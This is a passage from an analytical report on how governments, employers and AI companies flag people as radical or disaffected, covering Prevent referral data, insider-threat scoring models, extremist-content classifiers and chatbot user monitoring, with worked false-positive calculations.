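Autistic people, including those with suspected autism, accounted for 1,833 referrals in the year to September 2025, or 18% of the total. If they make up 2% of the population, they were about 11 times as likely as other people to be referred. But most referrals concern young people and nearly all concern males, and autism diagnoses are more common among boys. If autistic people make up 5% of a comparable population, the ratio falls to about four.

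There is little evidence that autism makes people radical. Brooks and Greenberg reviewed the research for Britain's health department in *Mental health, complex needs and vulnerability to radicalisation* (2021). They found one study that tested autism as a risk factor, and it found no significant association. In a separate study, autism experts considered it irresponsible to promote such a link, but they suggested that bullying and exclusion could make some autistic people more susceptible.

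One plausible explanation for the many referrals is that teachers mistake an intense interest for a sign of radicalization. A boy who talks about tanks and battles for months may look fixated to someone who has just taken a course on radicalization. Another is that some of these boys need help for other reasons, and teachers choose Prevent because no other service responds as fast. The published totals can't show how many referrals each explanation accounts for.

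The figures on ethnicity, which Henrys gives for 5,315 of the referrals and 1,100 of the adopted cases, allow a rough check. Panels adopted the equivalent of 23% of the referrals of White people (835 of 3,600), 17% of those of Asian people (159 of 949) and 15% of those of Black people (59 of 401). The lower rates for Asian and Black people could mean that they were referred on weaker grounds, but could also reflect differences between the groups in age or type of concern. Nearly half the referrals also had no ethnicity recorded.

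Stated beliefs make a larger difference to what happens next. The figures below are the Home Office figures for the year to March 2025.

| Type of concern | Referrals | Adopted by a panel | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme right-wing | 1,798 | 612 | 34% |
| Islamist | 870 | 226 | 26% |
| No ideology, but another sign of susceptibility | 1,908 | 198 | 10% |
| No ideology identified | 3,009 | 132 | 4% |

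The table shows that the referral stage and the panel stage select different people. Teachers and police officers refer thousands of people with no identifiable ideology, and panels adopt few of these cases. This doesn't prove that panels punish opinions, because a program against terrorism has to consider ideology. British law defines terrorism partly by its political, religious, racial or ideological purpose.

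People on both sides of British politics accuse Prevent of applying unequal standards. Shawcross thought officials might be using a very high threshold for Islamist extremism and a relatively low one for the extreme right. The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* recounts his evidence that 80% of police counter-terrorism investigations focused on Islamist terrorism, compared with 22% of Prevent referrals. Rights & Security International's *Independent review of Prevent dismisses expertise, minimises misogynist violence* replied that Shawcross had the opposite bias, because he wanted Prevent to pursue Islamist views even when they didn't promote violence, but far-right views only when there was a risk of violence.

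If people referred right-wing cases on weaker evidence, panels should adopt a smaller share of them than of Islamist cases, but they adopted a larger share. This counts somewhat against Shawcross, but it doesn't settle the question, because the panels may also have had a lower threshold for right-wing cases. The gap between investigations and referrals is weak evidence too. Investigations follow suspected terrorists, while more than a third of referrals concern children aged 11 to 15, and the two groups may not have the same mix of beliefs.

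Left-wing extremism accounted for only 32 Prevent referrals (0.3%) in the year to September 2025. Left-wing ideas have still attracted attention under the programme, mostly through what people read.

### Books, purchases and web addresses

In 2018 the University of Reading marked an essay by the Marxist academic Norman Geras on the ethics of socialist revolution as "security sensitive". *Preventing liberty not radicalisation* (Malik, 2023) recounts that students had to read it in a secure setting and were told not to leave copies where outsiders might see them. The essay was part of a university course, so reading it showed only that a student had done the assigned work. Elsewhere, police vetted a criminology lecturer's reading list. Gill and colleagues found no strong or consistent evidence that educational institutions foster radicalization. Where it happens at universities, they link it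 mainly to informal groups.

Some conservatives have also objected to having their views and reading associated with extremism. A document from the Home Office's Research, Information and Communications Unit singled out a number of books in connection with right-wing extremism. One of the writers listed says in The Spectator Australia that these included his own work, books by the conservative journalists Peter Hitchens and Melanie Phillips, and a book about the gangs that sexually abused girls in Rotherham. Godson complains that some Prevent analyses counted mainstream conservatives and Brexit supporters as part of the nonviolent extreme right.

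A unit that studies extremists may have a good reason to record what they read, since that can help it answer their propaganda. An article in The Spectator Australia describes a worse practice, listing books whose possession could point to radicalization. The same titles could serve either purpose, but using a book as a sign of radicalization also requires knowing how many harmless people own it, as with *The Turner Diaries*.

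US agencies have looked for similar signs in bank records. The House Judiciary Committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), a report by its Republican staff, describes material that banks received after the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. One document listed "the purchase of books (including religious texts)" and subscriptions to media with extremist views as possible evidence of homegrown violent extremism. The wording doesn't make clear whether the religious texts also had to contain extremist views.

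A bank could hardly apply the narrower meaning, because a card payment normally identifies the shop and the amount but not the book. The bank might see that a customer had spent $40 at an Islamic or Christian bookshop, but not whether the customer had bought a call to violence or a children's Bible. Even if the person who wrote the document meant something specific, the proxy becomes much broader when a bank applies it to payment data.

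According to the committee, law enforcement also suggested filtering messages on Zelle, a payment service, for "MAGA" and "TRUMP". The Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, distributed instructions for finding purchases by type of shop, including sporting goods stores that sell guns. The stated purpose was to investigate January 6 and detect further extremists. But tens of millions of Americans had just voted for Donald Trump, so his name in a payment message was almost useless as a clue unless investigators combined it with much more specific evidence.

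George Hill, a retired FBI analyst, testified that Bank of America gave the FBI a list of customers who had used its cards around Washington between January 5 and 7, 2021. He said anyone who had ever bought a gun with one of the bank's cards went to the top, regardless of when or where. Being in Washington on those days had some connection with the January 6 riot, but buying a hunting rifle years earlier in another state had almost none.

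Steven Jensen, who then ran the FBI's domestic terrorism operations, acted to withdraw the list from FBI systems because the leads contained no allegation of a federal crime. He was right to judge the leads by what the customers were alleged to have done. He also testified that the FBI had not asked for the list, though the committee argues that the documents show officials encouraging banks to share such data.

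France collects information on reading more directly. A 2015 law let its intelligence services run algorithms on communications data to detect terrorist threats, and a 2021 law extended this to full web addresses. The software isn't supposed to identify anyone at first. If it finds a suspicious pattern, an oversight commission gives an opinion, and the prime minister can then authorize the services to identify the person.

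A full web address reveals much more than the name of a website. It can show whether someone opened a newspaper's football results or its report on bomb attacks, and it often contains the headline, but it doesn't show whether the reader is a sympathizer, a frightened neighbor or a student writing an essay. Repeated visits to bomb-making instructions followed by a search for a building's floor plan would be far more informative than a visit to any one political page. Whether the French algorithms penalize unusual reading depends on which patterns they look for, and those are secret.

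### Software that recognizes extremist material

Developers typically train classifiers of extremist text on the magazines and speeches of terrorist groups, posts from forums popular with extremists, or material that platforms have already removed. They also need harmless examples, and the easiest to collect are ordinary posts about sport, music and family life. A classifier can separate these two collections almost perfectly just by recognizing the subject, so it may score well on tests even if it can't tell a terrorist group's statement from a news report that quotes it.

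Some developers save time by labeling every post from an extremist forum as extremist, including posts by visitors who went there to argue. A classifier trained on such data may learn the forum's vocabulary and flag anyone who uses it, including researchers, moderators and former members who speak out against the group.

These legitimate uses all produce text or video that resembles propaganda, but the resemblance has a different cause in each case. Journalists quote slogans and name leaders. Academics may use a movement's special terms more densely than its own members do. People who argue against a conspiracy theory have to repeat it first. War crimes investigators sometimes need footage that was published by the people who committed the crimes, because it shows the perpetrators' faces.

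Large-scale removals have already destroyed or hidden evidence of abuses. In 2017 YouTube removed thousands of videos of the Syrian war after it began using machine learning to find extremist content. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social media material it had cited in its reports as evidence of abuses and found that about 11% was no longer available, though some users may have deleted their own posts.

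An overall error rate can hide this problem almost completely. In 2018 the British government announced a tool from ASI Data Science for detecting Islamic State videos. The government said the tool found 94% of the group's propaganda, and that only 50 of a million randomly chosen videos would need human review. That would be a false positive rate of about 0.005%.

But suppose that 1,000 of the million videos are news reports, documentaries or war-crimes evidence that contain the group's footage, and that all 50 flags fall on them. The tool would then flag 5% of those videos, a thousand times its overall rate. The government's figure could be accurate and still greatly understate the risk to a Syrian journalist who uses the group's footage. Developers can test for this by collecting several hundred such videos and reporting the tool's error rate on them separately.

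Newer language models should be better at telling whether a writer endorses violence, but they will still struggle with a bare link, a video shared without comment, or an ironic remark, because the person's reason for posting isn't in the post.

A mistaken referral can lead to a police visit, which is more serious than having a post wrongly removed. That difference matters more as governments begin to search for people rather than material. The Home Office is testing new ways to "spot and refer" people at risk of radicalization online, partly because more children are being arrested for terrorism-related activity. If such a tool referred everyone who watched Islamic State footage, it would include people who work with that footage every day, and probably rank them high because they watch the most.

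### Systems that treat dissent as a target, or nearly do

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang treats a very wide range of behavior as suspicious, and the consequences are severe. The government presents it as part of its Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism, and Xinjiang did suffer deadly attacks before the campaign. But Human Rights Watch found in the reverse-engineered police app that officers were supposed to look into people who collected money for mosques with enthusiasm, as well as those with the quiet household habits described earlier. A devout man who gathers donations and a recluse who avoids his neighbors both attract attention, although they have little in common except that neither behaves as the state prefers.

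Leaked Chinese documents show how quickly people could be punished after being flagged. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government calls education and training, in practice detention camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. Together, that is about two-thirds of those flagged. British officials, by contrast, close most Prevent referrals without a panel discussion, and the support offered is voluntary.

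The United States screens foreigners for their opinions, though much more narrowly than China screens people in Xinjiang. In 2025 the State Department began using AI to help review student visa holders' social media accounts, so that it could cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas, the Palestinian group that the US designates as terrorist. The department says that people who support terrorists threaten national security and have no right to a visa. It also told consular officers to check student applicants' online presence for hostility toward US citizens, culture, government, institutions or founding principles.

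Support for Hamas can mean sending it money, praising its attacks, or marching against the war in Gaza beside someone who does either. A classifier trained on clear cases of praise would probably give weight to words such as "resistance", "occupation" and "Gaza", which critics of Israel use whether or not they approve of Hamas. The instruction about hostility to the government is even broader, because it targets distrust of authority itself. A student who has called US foreign policy criminal could fit that description without supporting any armed group.

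National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which President Trump signed on September 25, 2025, has brought citizens' opinions closer to domestic counter-terrorism. Its purpose is to investigate and disrupt political violence and intimidation meant to suppress lawful activity or obstruct the rule of law, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025). It assigns this work to the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, teams that the FBI leads with other agencies.

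The memorandum lists several viewpoints as "common threads" in this violence, including anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity; extremism on migration, race and gender; and hostility toward people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. It also lists support for overthrowing the government, which is much closer to violence than the others. The Standing's *Trump signs NSPM-7 directing DOJ and FBI to investigate political beliefs* (2025), a critical account, describes the views as indicators that authorize investigations before anyone has acted. That goes further than the memorandum, which presents them as features of violence that has already occurred.

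The distinction may not last once investigators use the list. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that NSPM-7 creates no new legal authority but signals that the government will use existing statutes aggressively, and that the Treasury intends to trace the money behind violent networks. According to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*, the attorney general may recommend designating a group as a domestic terrorist organization if its members' activities meet the definition of domestic terrorism. She sent federal prosecutors and law enforcement agencies instructions for carrying out the memorandum on December 4, 2025.

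Baker McKenzie's *North America federal strategy targets domestic terrorism* (2025) expects scrutiny of nonprofits and donors involved in advocacy, including those with foreign donors or campaigns on race and immigration. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that the memorandum treats civil society as an enemy within. Investigators can reasonably examine a group's funding if its members have planned an attack, but if they choose the group because it opposes deportations, they are using its opinion in place of evidence of a plan.

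The list has a close counterpart on the political right. After the Capitol attack, the FBI shared material with banks to warn them about domestic violent extremists. The House Judiciary Committee says that such material described Americans who opposed gun regulations, open borders, COVID-19 lockdowns, vaccine mandates or the "deep state" as potential domestic terrorists. Some violent people on the right did hold these opinions, just as some violent people on the left are anti-capitalists.

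Both lists include a view that is common among attackers but don't account for how common it is among everyone else. An investigator who started with a threat or a purchase of explosives would have far fewer people to consider, and could still use the suspect's politics later to understand the motive.

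## How do insider-threat programs score disaffection?

An employer owns the computers its staff use, so it can watch their conduct more closely than the police can. It can see, for example, who copied 4,000 files on a Sunday night. Many insider-threat programs also score attitudes, on the theory that people usually turn against an employer some time before they act, and that spotting the early signs leaves time to intervene.

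The score usually has two sources. One is computer activity, which software compares with a normal pattern for the employee or the job, so an action can raise the score just by being rare. The other is psychosocial data, meaning signs of mood, character or loyalty that a manager reports or software infers from messages. *A behavioral risk model for the early detection of insider risks*, a diagram from the monitoring-software company DTEX Systems, combines the two. Email activity, web access and travel records feed into observations, which also include personnel information and which feed into indicators. The list of indicators includes both "Harvesting data" and "Disgruntled employee".

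### The critical pathway

Many of these programs are based on the critical pathway model, which Shaw and Sellers set out in its best-known form in 2015. In the model, an employee arrives with predispositions, such as a personality disorder or a history of breaking rules. Stress at home or at work then leads to "concerning behaviors", the organization handles them badly, and the risk of an attack grows. The employer is therefore partly to blame, which a score based only on the employee leaves out.

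Baweja and colleagues found solid evidence that predispositions are relevant to insider attacks, but they call the pathway a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model. The case studies behind it can't show how strongly any one trait is linked to an attack. Some traits, including introversion and narcissism, are so common that using them for prediction would produce many false positives.

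### Twelve signs and their weights

*Identifying at-Risk Employees* (2010) describes one of the most detailed psychosocial models, which Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues built at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center. They asked managers and human resources (HR) staff which behaviors worried them, and settled on 12 indicators. HR experts then estimated how often each indicator occurs in a severe form and how much it should count when it occurs alone.

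| Indicator | Estimated share of staff per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Disgruntlement | 2.5% | 0.40 |
| Disregard for authority | 7.5% | 0.34 |
| Disengagement | 4.0% | 0.31 |
| Not accepting feedback | 6.0% | 0.28 |
| Anger management issues | 1.9% | 0.26 |
| Stress | 3.0% | 0.20 |
| Self-centeredness | 10.0% | 0.18 |
| Poor performance | 2.0% | 0.16 |
| Personal issues | 8.0% | 0.14 |
| Confrontational behavior | 6.3% | 0.12 |
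| Lack of dependability | 3.8% | 0.06 |
| Absenteeism | 1.0% | 0.06 |

The three heaviest weights go to disgruntlement, disregard for authority and disengagement, all of which an independent-minded employee could easily show. Disgruntlement includes strong feelings about being underpaid or passed over for promotion. Disregard for authority includes ignoring rules or feeling above them. A disengaged employee "keeps to self" and avoids meetings, and disengagement counts more than twice as much as confrontational behavior such as bullying and intimidation.

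The percentages are estimates too. The experts' first answers seemed inflated, so the researchers instead asked them how many cases they would expect each year among about 4,000 employees.

The model is a Bayesian network in which each indicator is either present or absent and a final node gives the risk. Twelve such indicators can combine in $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways, too many to rate by hand. Two HR experts therefore rated 110 invented employees who had between zero and five of the indicators, and an algorithm used those ratings to fill in the rest. If nobody has recorded whether an employee shows an indicator, the network uses that indicator's estimated frequency in the workforce.

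### A test against opinions

To test the model, Greitzer and colleagues recruited nine other HR professionals and a line manager. Each sorted the same 24 fictional employees from "no concern" to "highest concern". The researchers trained the network on nine people's answers, used it to predict the tenth person's, and repeated this for all ten. The predictions accounted for about 60% of the variation in the answers ($R^2 = 0.598$), compared with 25% for a simple count of the signs.

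This shows that the network can imitate HR staff. It wasn't tested on new cases, since the nine people in each training set had rated the same 24 employees as the tenth. The employees were fictional, so none had stolen or sabotaged anything. The researchers acknowledged that the strongest test would be to predict real insider acts, which would take several years of data collection and was beyond their study.

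The ten raters also disagreed sharply about some of the signs most relevant to this report. One ranked disengagement as the most important of the 12 signs, and another ranked it as the least. For a fictional employee whose only sign was disregard for authority, their scores ranged from 14 to 93, with an average of 47. The average score for an employee with chronic unexplained absences and a formal reprimand for poor work was 15.

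The network's scores fell into two clusters with a gap between them. Everyone above the gap had at least one of the five signs that the experts considered most serious, which are the top five in the table. The researchers suggested that the gap might be a natural threshold for monitoring someone more closely. They did not work out how many people that would be. If the signs occur independently, the share of staff with at least one of the five in a given year is

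$1 - (0.975 \times 0.925 \times 0.960 \times 0.940 \times 0.981) \approx 0.20$

or about 800 of 4,000 employees. The signs probably cluster in the same people, which would lower the number, but it can't fall below the 300 expected to disregard authority. Greitzer and colleagues had themselves argued that self-centeredness alone shouldn't cause alarm, because an employer would then have to monitor 10% of its workforce.

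They proposed as safeguards that managers record only behavior that gravely concerned them, that analysts combine the result with computer data, and that nobody be punished based on the score alone. These safeguards would reduce the harm of a false alarm, but nobody knows how often the alarms would be false.

### Hostility to the police on YouTube

The managers in that scheme would know the people they rated, but Kandias and colleagues at the Athens University of Economics and Business searched public posts by strangers. They looked for hostility to the police and other authorities because earlier research had described insiders who were angry with authority figures.

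The dataset covered 12,964 users from a Greek YouTube community and about 2 million comments written between 2005 and 2012. A sociologist labeled 900 training comments in each language, 430 as hostile to the authorities and 470 as not hostile. The best classifier, a logistic regression, labeled 81% of the test comments correctly. It wrongly labeled 12% of the non-hostile comments as hostile.

The data contained no insider cases, so the 81% measures only the classifier's agreement with the sociologist about what a comment expresses. A second classifier, trained on about 44,000 comments labeled for the writer's overall attitude, picked out many of the same people. This is some evidence that both classifiers detected the same attitude, but not that the attitude leads to sabotage.

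Small errors per comment can become large errors per person. If a classifier misreads a share $f$ of harmless comments, and one hit is enough to mark the writer, the chance of marking a harmless person who writes $n$ comments is

$1 - (1 - f)^n$

With $f = 0.12$ and $n = 20$, the tool would mark about 92% of harmless users who had written 20 comments.

That figure is too high for the actual study. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but the classifier will misread many comments by a person who often writes about the police and hardly any by a person who writes about cooking. Kandias and colleagues also counted a comment as hostile only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 72%, and they used a voting system to combine the evidence on each user. The classifier therefore marked only 11,986 comments as hostile, about 0.6% of the total. Even if every one of those was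 a mistake, the formula would give about 11% for someone with 20 comments and about 70% for someone with 200, so the risk of a false flag grows with how much a person writes.

The study nevertheless classified 4,850 users, or 37%, as hostile to the authorities. Only 1,400 users were classified that way from their own comments, so at least 3,450 must have been flagged because of videos they had uploaded, saved as favorites or put in playlists. The software couldn't analyze the videos themselves, so it classified each one by the comments underneath. A user could be classified as hostile for saving a video of a demonstration if a stranger had insulted the police in the comments.

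Kandias and colleagues accepted that such checks need strict limits, and suggested using them with explicit consent or on shortlisted candidates for key jobs in critical infrastructure. A year later, the same group showed in *History of Information* (Gritzalis, Kandias and colleagues, 2014) how easily the method could be used on the same YouTube data to sort people into radicals, conservatives and neutrals. They called this a "horror story" and warned that such profiling could lead to discrimination at work and self-censorship.

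The same paper defends scoring in exceptional cases, such as selecting security officers. One of its proposals comes close to measuring conformity directly. An employer would calculate how active and influential the members of a team are on Twitter, define an acceptable range, and check whether a newcomer falls inside it. The proposal is based on research that links insider attacks to poor relations at work, but someone who rarely uses Twitter may get on well with colleagues who use it all day.

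### Anger in email

Employers usually have their employees' email, which is more revealing than YouTube comments. In *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I*, Shaw, Payri and colleagues (2013) studied how often negative emails also contain signs of insider risk. They wrote one scale for negativity and another for risk, and had trained coders apply both to 994 random emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

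About 22% of the emails contained some negativity, usually very little, and only about 16% of those also contained a sign of insider risk. Every email with a risk sign was negative, so investigators may be able to rule out emails with no negativity. But Shaw and colleagues warned that searching for negativity alone would produce a very high rate of false positives.

The more specific scale had problems too. The researchers also applied it to people they had chosen for their known behavior or state of mind.

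| Source of the messages | Average insider-risk score |
|---|---|
| Random Enron emails | 0.07 |
| Ten people who went on to commit insider attacks | 17.9 |
| People in online chat rooms about depression and anxiety | 25.7 |
| Disgruntled Enron employees with no known insider act | 26.8 |

The scale easily distinguished troubled people's emails from a random email, but it did not distinguish dangerous troubled people from harmless ones. If anything, it scored the harmless ones higher. The samples are small, and the researchers had picked the Enron employees because they complained. They checked that these employees had committed no insider act only by searching for their names on Google. Still, an employer would buy such a scale to tell which angry employees are dangerous.

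The negativity scale also picks up remarks that many people would consider reasonable. "I have always done my best for the Company" can count as a protest, and "please listen to me" as a sign of discomfort. At Enron, where senior executives were committing fraud, some of the angriest employees may have been those who knew the most about it.

### SOFIT and the experts' weights

Later researchers made the lists of signs much longer. In *Modeling Expert Judgments of Insider Threat Using Ontology Structure*, Greitzer, Purl and colleagues describe SOFIT (Sociotechnical and Organizational Factors for Insider Threat). It has 271 factors for individuals, from editing audit logs to being "Overly Critical" or "Rebellious-Nonconforming", and 49 for organizations, such as poor security practices. Their study left out protective factors, which would lower a score.

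Thirteen experts rated 202 of the individual indicators from 0 (no concern) to 100, and every indicator averaged above 20. Seven of the experts then ranked 45 invented cases each, and the researchers calculated how much each class of indicator moved a case up the ranking. The standardized weight was 0.33 for moving large amounts of data and 0.31 for major security violations. Attitude, the class that covers disgruntlement and excessive criticism, had a weight of 0.23, the same as unusual patterns of data access. Disloyalty had a weight of 0.21.

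When the experts judged whole cases, they gave almost no weight to the class of personality traits that includes nonconformity (0.02, too small to distinguish from zero) or to radical beliefs (0.00). But they treated a bad attitude as seriously as odd behavior on the network. A program that counted all the indicators equally would miss this difference. In the study, a plain count predicted the experts' rankings about half as well as a model with a weight for each class.

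Like the 2010 model, this one was tested for agreement with experts. Greitzer and colleagues say such models can't be validated without real operational data.

### Synthetic employees and language models

Real data are scarce because employers seldom publish their employees' logs and are even less likely to disclose insider attacks. Many researchers therefore use a synthetic dataset from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University. It contains about 17 months of simulated logins, emails, web visits, file copies and USB drive use at a company, along with each fictional employee's scores for five personality traits. It also includes a few attacks that follow written scenarios. In one, a system administrator becomes disgruntled, steals a supervisor's password with a keylogger, and sends the whole company an alarming message from the supervisor's account.

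A high score on this dataset shows that a tool can process millions of log entries and find the planted attacks among them. The dataset also allows a fair comparison between tools. It can't show whether disgruntled administrators are more dangerous, because its designers made the administrator in the scenario both disgruntled and dangerous. They also chose how common harmless discontent would be.

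The choice of version also has a large effect on a tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Version 4.2 has 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 employees, while version 6.2 has 5 among 4,000. Suppose a tool catches 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On version 4.2 it would produce 63 correct flags and about 9 wrong ones, a precision of 87%. On version 6.2 it would produce 4 or 5 correct flags and about 40 wrong ones, a precision of about 10%. The same tool would be even less precise at an employer with a smaller share of malicious insiders.

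Language models have since entered research and commercial products. In 2025 Microsoft announced an AI agent for Purview that sorts insider-risk alerts and highlights the most urgent ones for investigators. A language model should be much better than a word list at recognizing sarcasm, or at interpreting an administrator's plan to "kill the server tonight" as routine maintenance.

This addresses the kind of error that made the Athens classifier misread 12% of harmless comments. But even if a model recognizes anger perfectly, someone still has to decide how much anger should count. If the model's instructions list disgruntlement as a warning sign, it will find more disgruntled employees, including harmless ones whom a cruder tool would have missed. Operators also can't assume that a newer model will raise few false alarms, since false positive rates differed widely among the models in the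 OrgForge-IT benchmark.

### Whistleblowers and critics of policy

A whistleblower is likely to raise both halves of an insider-risk score. Suppose an accountant at the electricity company discovers that safety inspections were faked. The accountant opens old files unrelated to current work, copies some of them, stays late, and writes to a regulator. These actions look like data theft. The accountant is also angry with management and has stopped going to lunch with colleagues, which can count as disaffection.

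Some lists of concerning behaviors include making a complaint. The list by Shaw and colleagues includes going around a supervisor to someone more senior and, in some settings, filing complaints or protests against other employees or supervisors. An employee who suspects a supervisor of fraud would have to do one of these things to report it.

The researchers also applied their insider-risk scale to a public critic, Greg Smith, who resigned from the bank Goldman Sachs in 2012 and criticized its ethics in the New York Times. His article scored 46, compared with 34 for messages by Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave classified files to WikiLeaks. The article may have scored high partly because it was long. But the researchers listed Smith, who had published a signed opinion rather than leaked secrets, with Manning and a sailor convicted of supporting terrorists among the cases that their scales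 successfully distinguished from ordinary Enron email.

President Obama's Executive Order 13587, signed in 2011 after Manning's disclosures, led US federal agencies to set up insider-threat programs. It also bars these programs from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. That protection is supposed to cover an employee who takes evidence of fraud to an inspector general, but it generally doesn't cover one who gives classified evidence to a newspaper.

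Software can't easily apply this distinction because employees do much the same things on their computers before either kind of disclosure. To follow the rule, an agency would have to exclude contacts with inspectors general from the score and tell its analysts what to do when an alert turns out to involve a complaint.

Official guidance has sometimes encouraged staff to treat dissent as a threat. A 2012 Defense Department strategy described leaking as "tantamount to aiding the enemies of the United States", whatever the leak revealed. A training test the department used in 2013 presented a fictional employee called Hema, who often visited family in India, had money troubles, and "speaks openly of unhappiness with U.S. foreign policy". The correct answer was that she posed a high threat. Debt can make someone easier to bribe, and foreign travel can matter in a job with access to secrets.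 But Hema was open about her unhappiness with foreign policy, and millions of harmless Americans shared it.

### Did colleagues see it coming?

The case for psychosocial scoring is serious because, after many insider crimes, investigators found that people at work had noticed something wrong. Greitzer and colleagues cite a study of banking and finance in which 80% of the insiders had already drawn official attention for behavior such as lateness, arguments or poor work. In another study, 85% of insiders had a grievance before they attacked. In a third, signs of disgruntlement appeared between 1 and 48 months beforehand. If managers knew and did nothing, it seems reasonable to record the signs and act on them sooner.

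These figures all describe people who were caught, and none gives the share of harmless employees who were late, argued or did poor work over the same period. Colleagues may also remember a quarrel more readily after an arrest. Greitzer and colleagues cite a 1998 complaint that psychological profiling lacked valid data on "good" employees.

Suppose that 4 of 4,000 employees will commit an insider crime and that 80% of such offenders show a warning sign. A manager who investigated everyone with a sign would investigate about 3 future offenders. If 20% of harmless employees also show a sign, the manager would investigate about 800 of them too, and if 5% do, about 200. The evidence that defenders of these programs usually cite is compatible with either rate.

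An employer could get the missing figure without waiting for another crime. An outsider would read the personnel files of known insiders and of randomly chosen colleagues in similar jobs, without knowing which were which, and count the signs in both groups. The developers of the critical pathway have begun to compare confirmed insiders with ordinary staff, but their results are preliminary.

Defenders can also argue that an early warning is useful even when it is wrong, because a disgruntled employee may need help. In the cases behind the third study, employees had sometimes been disgruntled for over a year, and the researchers believed that timely action could have prevented most of the attacks. A manager can settle a pay dispute or move someone to a more suitable job without deciding whether that person will become a saboteur. But the same researchers found that managers' ill-considered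 responses had often made things worse. Greitzer and colleagues also cite evidence that employees who resent surveillance are less committed to their work and sometimes retaliate in secret. A high score that leads to closer monitoring instead of a conversation may therefore give a harmless employee a new grievance.

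## What happens when AI companies score their users and critics?

An employer can talk to a worried or angry employee, but an AI company usually knows its users only through what they type. In autumn 2026, a Florida woman allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic reported her, and deputies arrested her at home, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). A threat like that is a strong reason to investigate. Most of what people write to chatbots is harder to judge, and the companies have published little about how often they misjudge it.

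### From a flagged message to the police

OpenAI describes how it monitors ChatGPT users in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automatic tools, including classifiers and language models, scan what users write and do. Trained staff review the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account, or send the case for a deeper investigation that rates the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal a ban, but the policy describes no way to contest a police referral.

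Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that the company has either given written instructions or specially trained, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Several can monitor one conversation at once, each for a different kind of violation.

OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations, because a message that seems harmless alone may be part of something worrying. This can reduce false alarms or add to them. As with the YouTube comments, the more a person writes, the greater the risk of a false flag, but a company can make mistakes less likely by waiting for a second flag before it acts. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages, someone who sends 5,000 a year has a 39% chance of at least one false flag but only a 9% chance of two or more.

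Waiting for repeated flags before acting does little to protect a crime novelist who asks about murder every week. The classifier may make the same mistake each time, and a reviewer who sees the flags could read them as a sign of a growing obsession.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. Later editions report 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). These totals don't measure danger, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban.

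In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. If those were the only mistakes, about 0.4% of all bans were wrong. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. Neither assumption is very plausible, because a wrongly banned user may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, and someone running hundreds of spam accounts has little reason to appeal.

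Appeals also can't reveal a penalty that is part of the policy. If a rule treats a harmless opinion as a violation, a reviewer who applies the rule correctly will uphold the ban.

### Clio and the false alarms it found

Anthropic's Clio tool can find some of these mistakes without waiting for an appeal. It uses a language model to summarize conversations, then groups similar summaries into clusters and titles each one. Clio hides small clusters to protect privacy in ordinary research, but a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to individual accounts in safety investigations.

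*Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic used the Clio tool to check its safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71. In clusters with many flags but low ratings, the flags were probably false alarms.

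Several of these clusters were plainly harmless. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, possibly because résumés contain the kind of personal details that also appear in attempts to track someone. They also flagged programming questions related to security or networking, conversations about combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and too many conversations about choosing a profile picture. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

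None of the published false alarms involved political opinions, but the method would have trouble finding ones that did. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct. If both Claude and the classifiers mistook radical politics for danger, their scores would agree and the cluster wouldn't stand out. Clio also finds only patterns that many conversations share, so it could easily miss a mistake that affects a few people with very unusual interests.

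Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look at political conversations. Claude selected conversations about politics and voting, and staff reviewed the resulting clusters. Many were harmless, such as requests to explain the political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was campaign work, which its rules prohibited. Still, people who discussed politics were more likely to have their conversations examined than people who discussed gardening.

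Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action against accounts based on Clio's clusters alone. Later research has focused on privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), for example, studies how private information might be extracted from Clio's summaries. The July 2026 figures on bans and appeals don't include an updated false positive rate for the classifiers.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, before taking her own life, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

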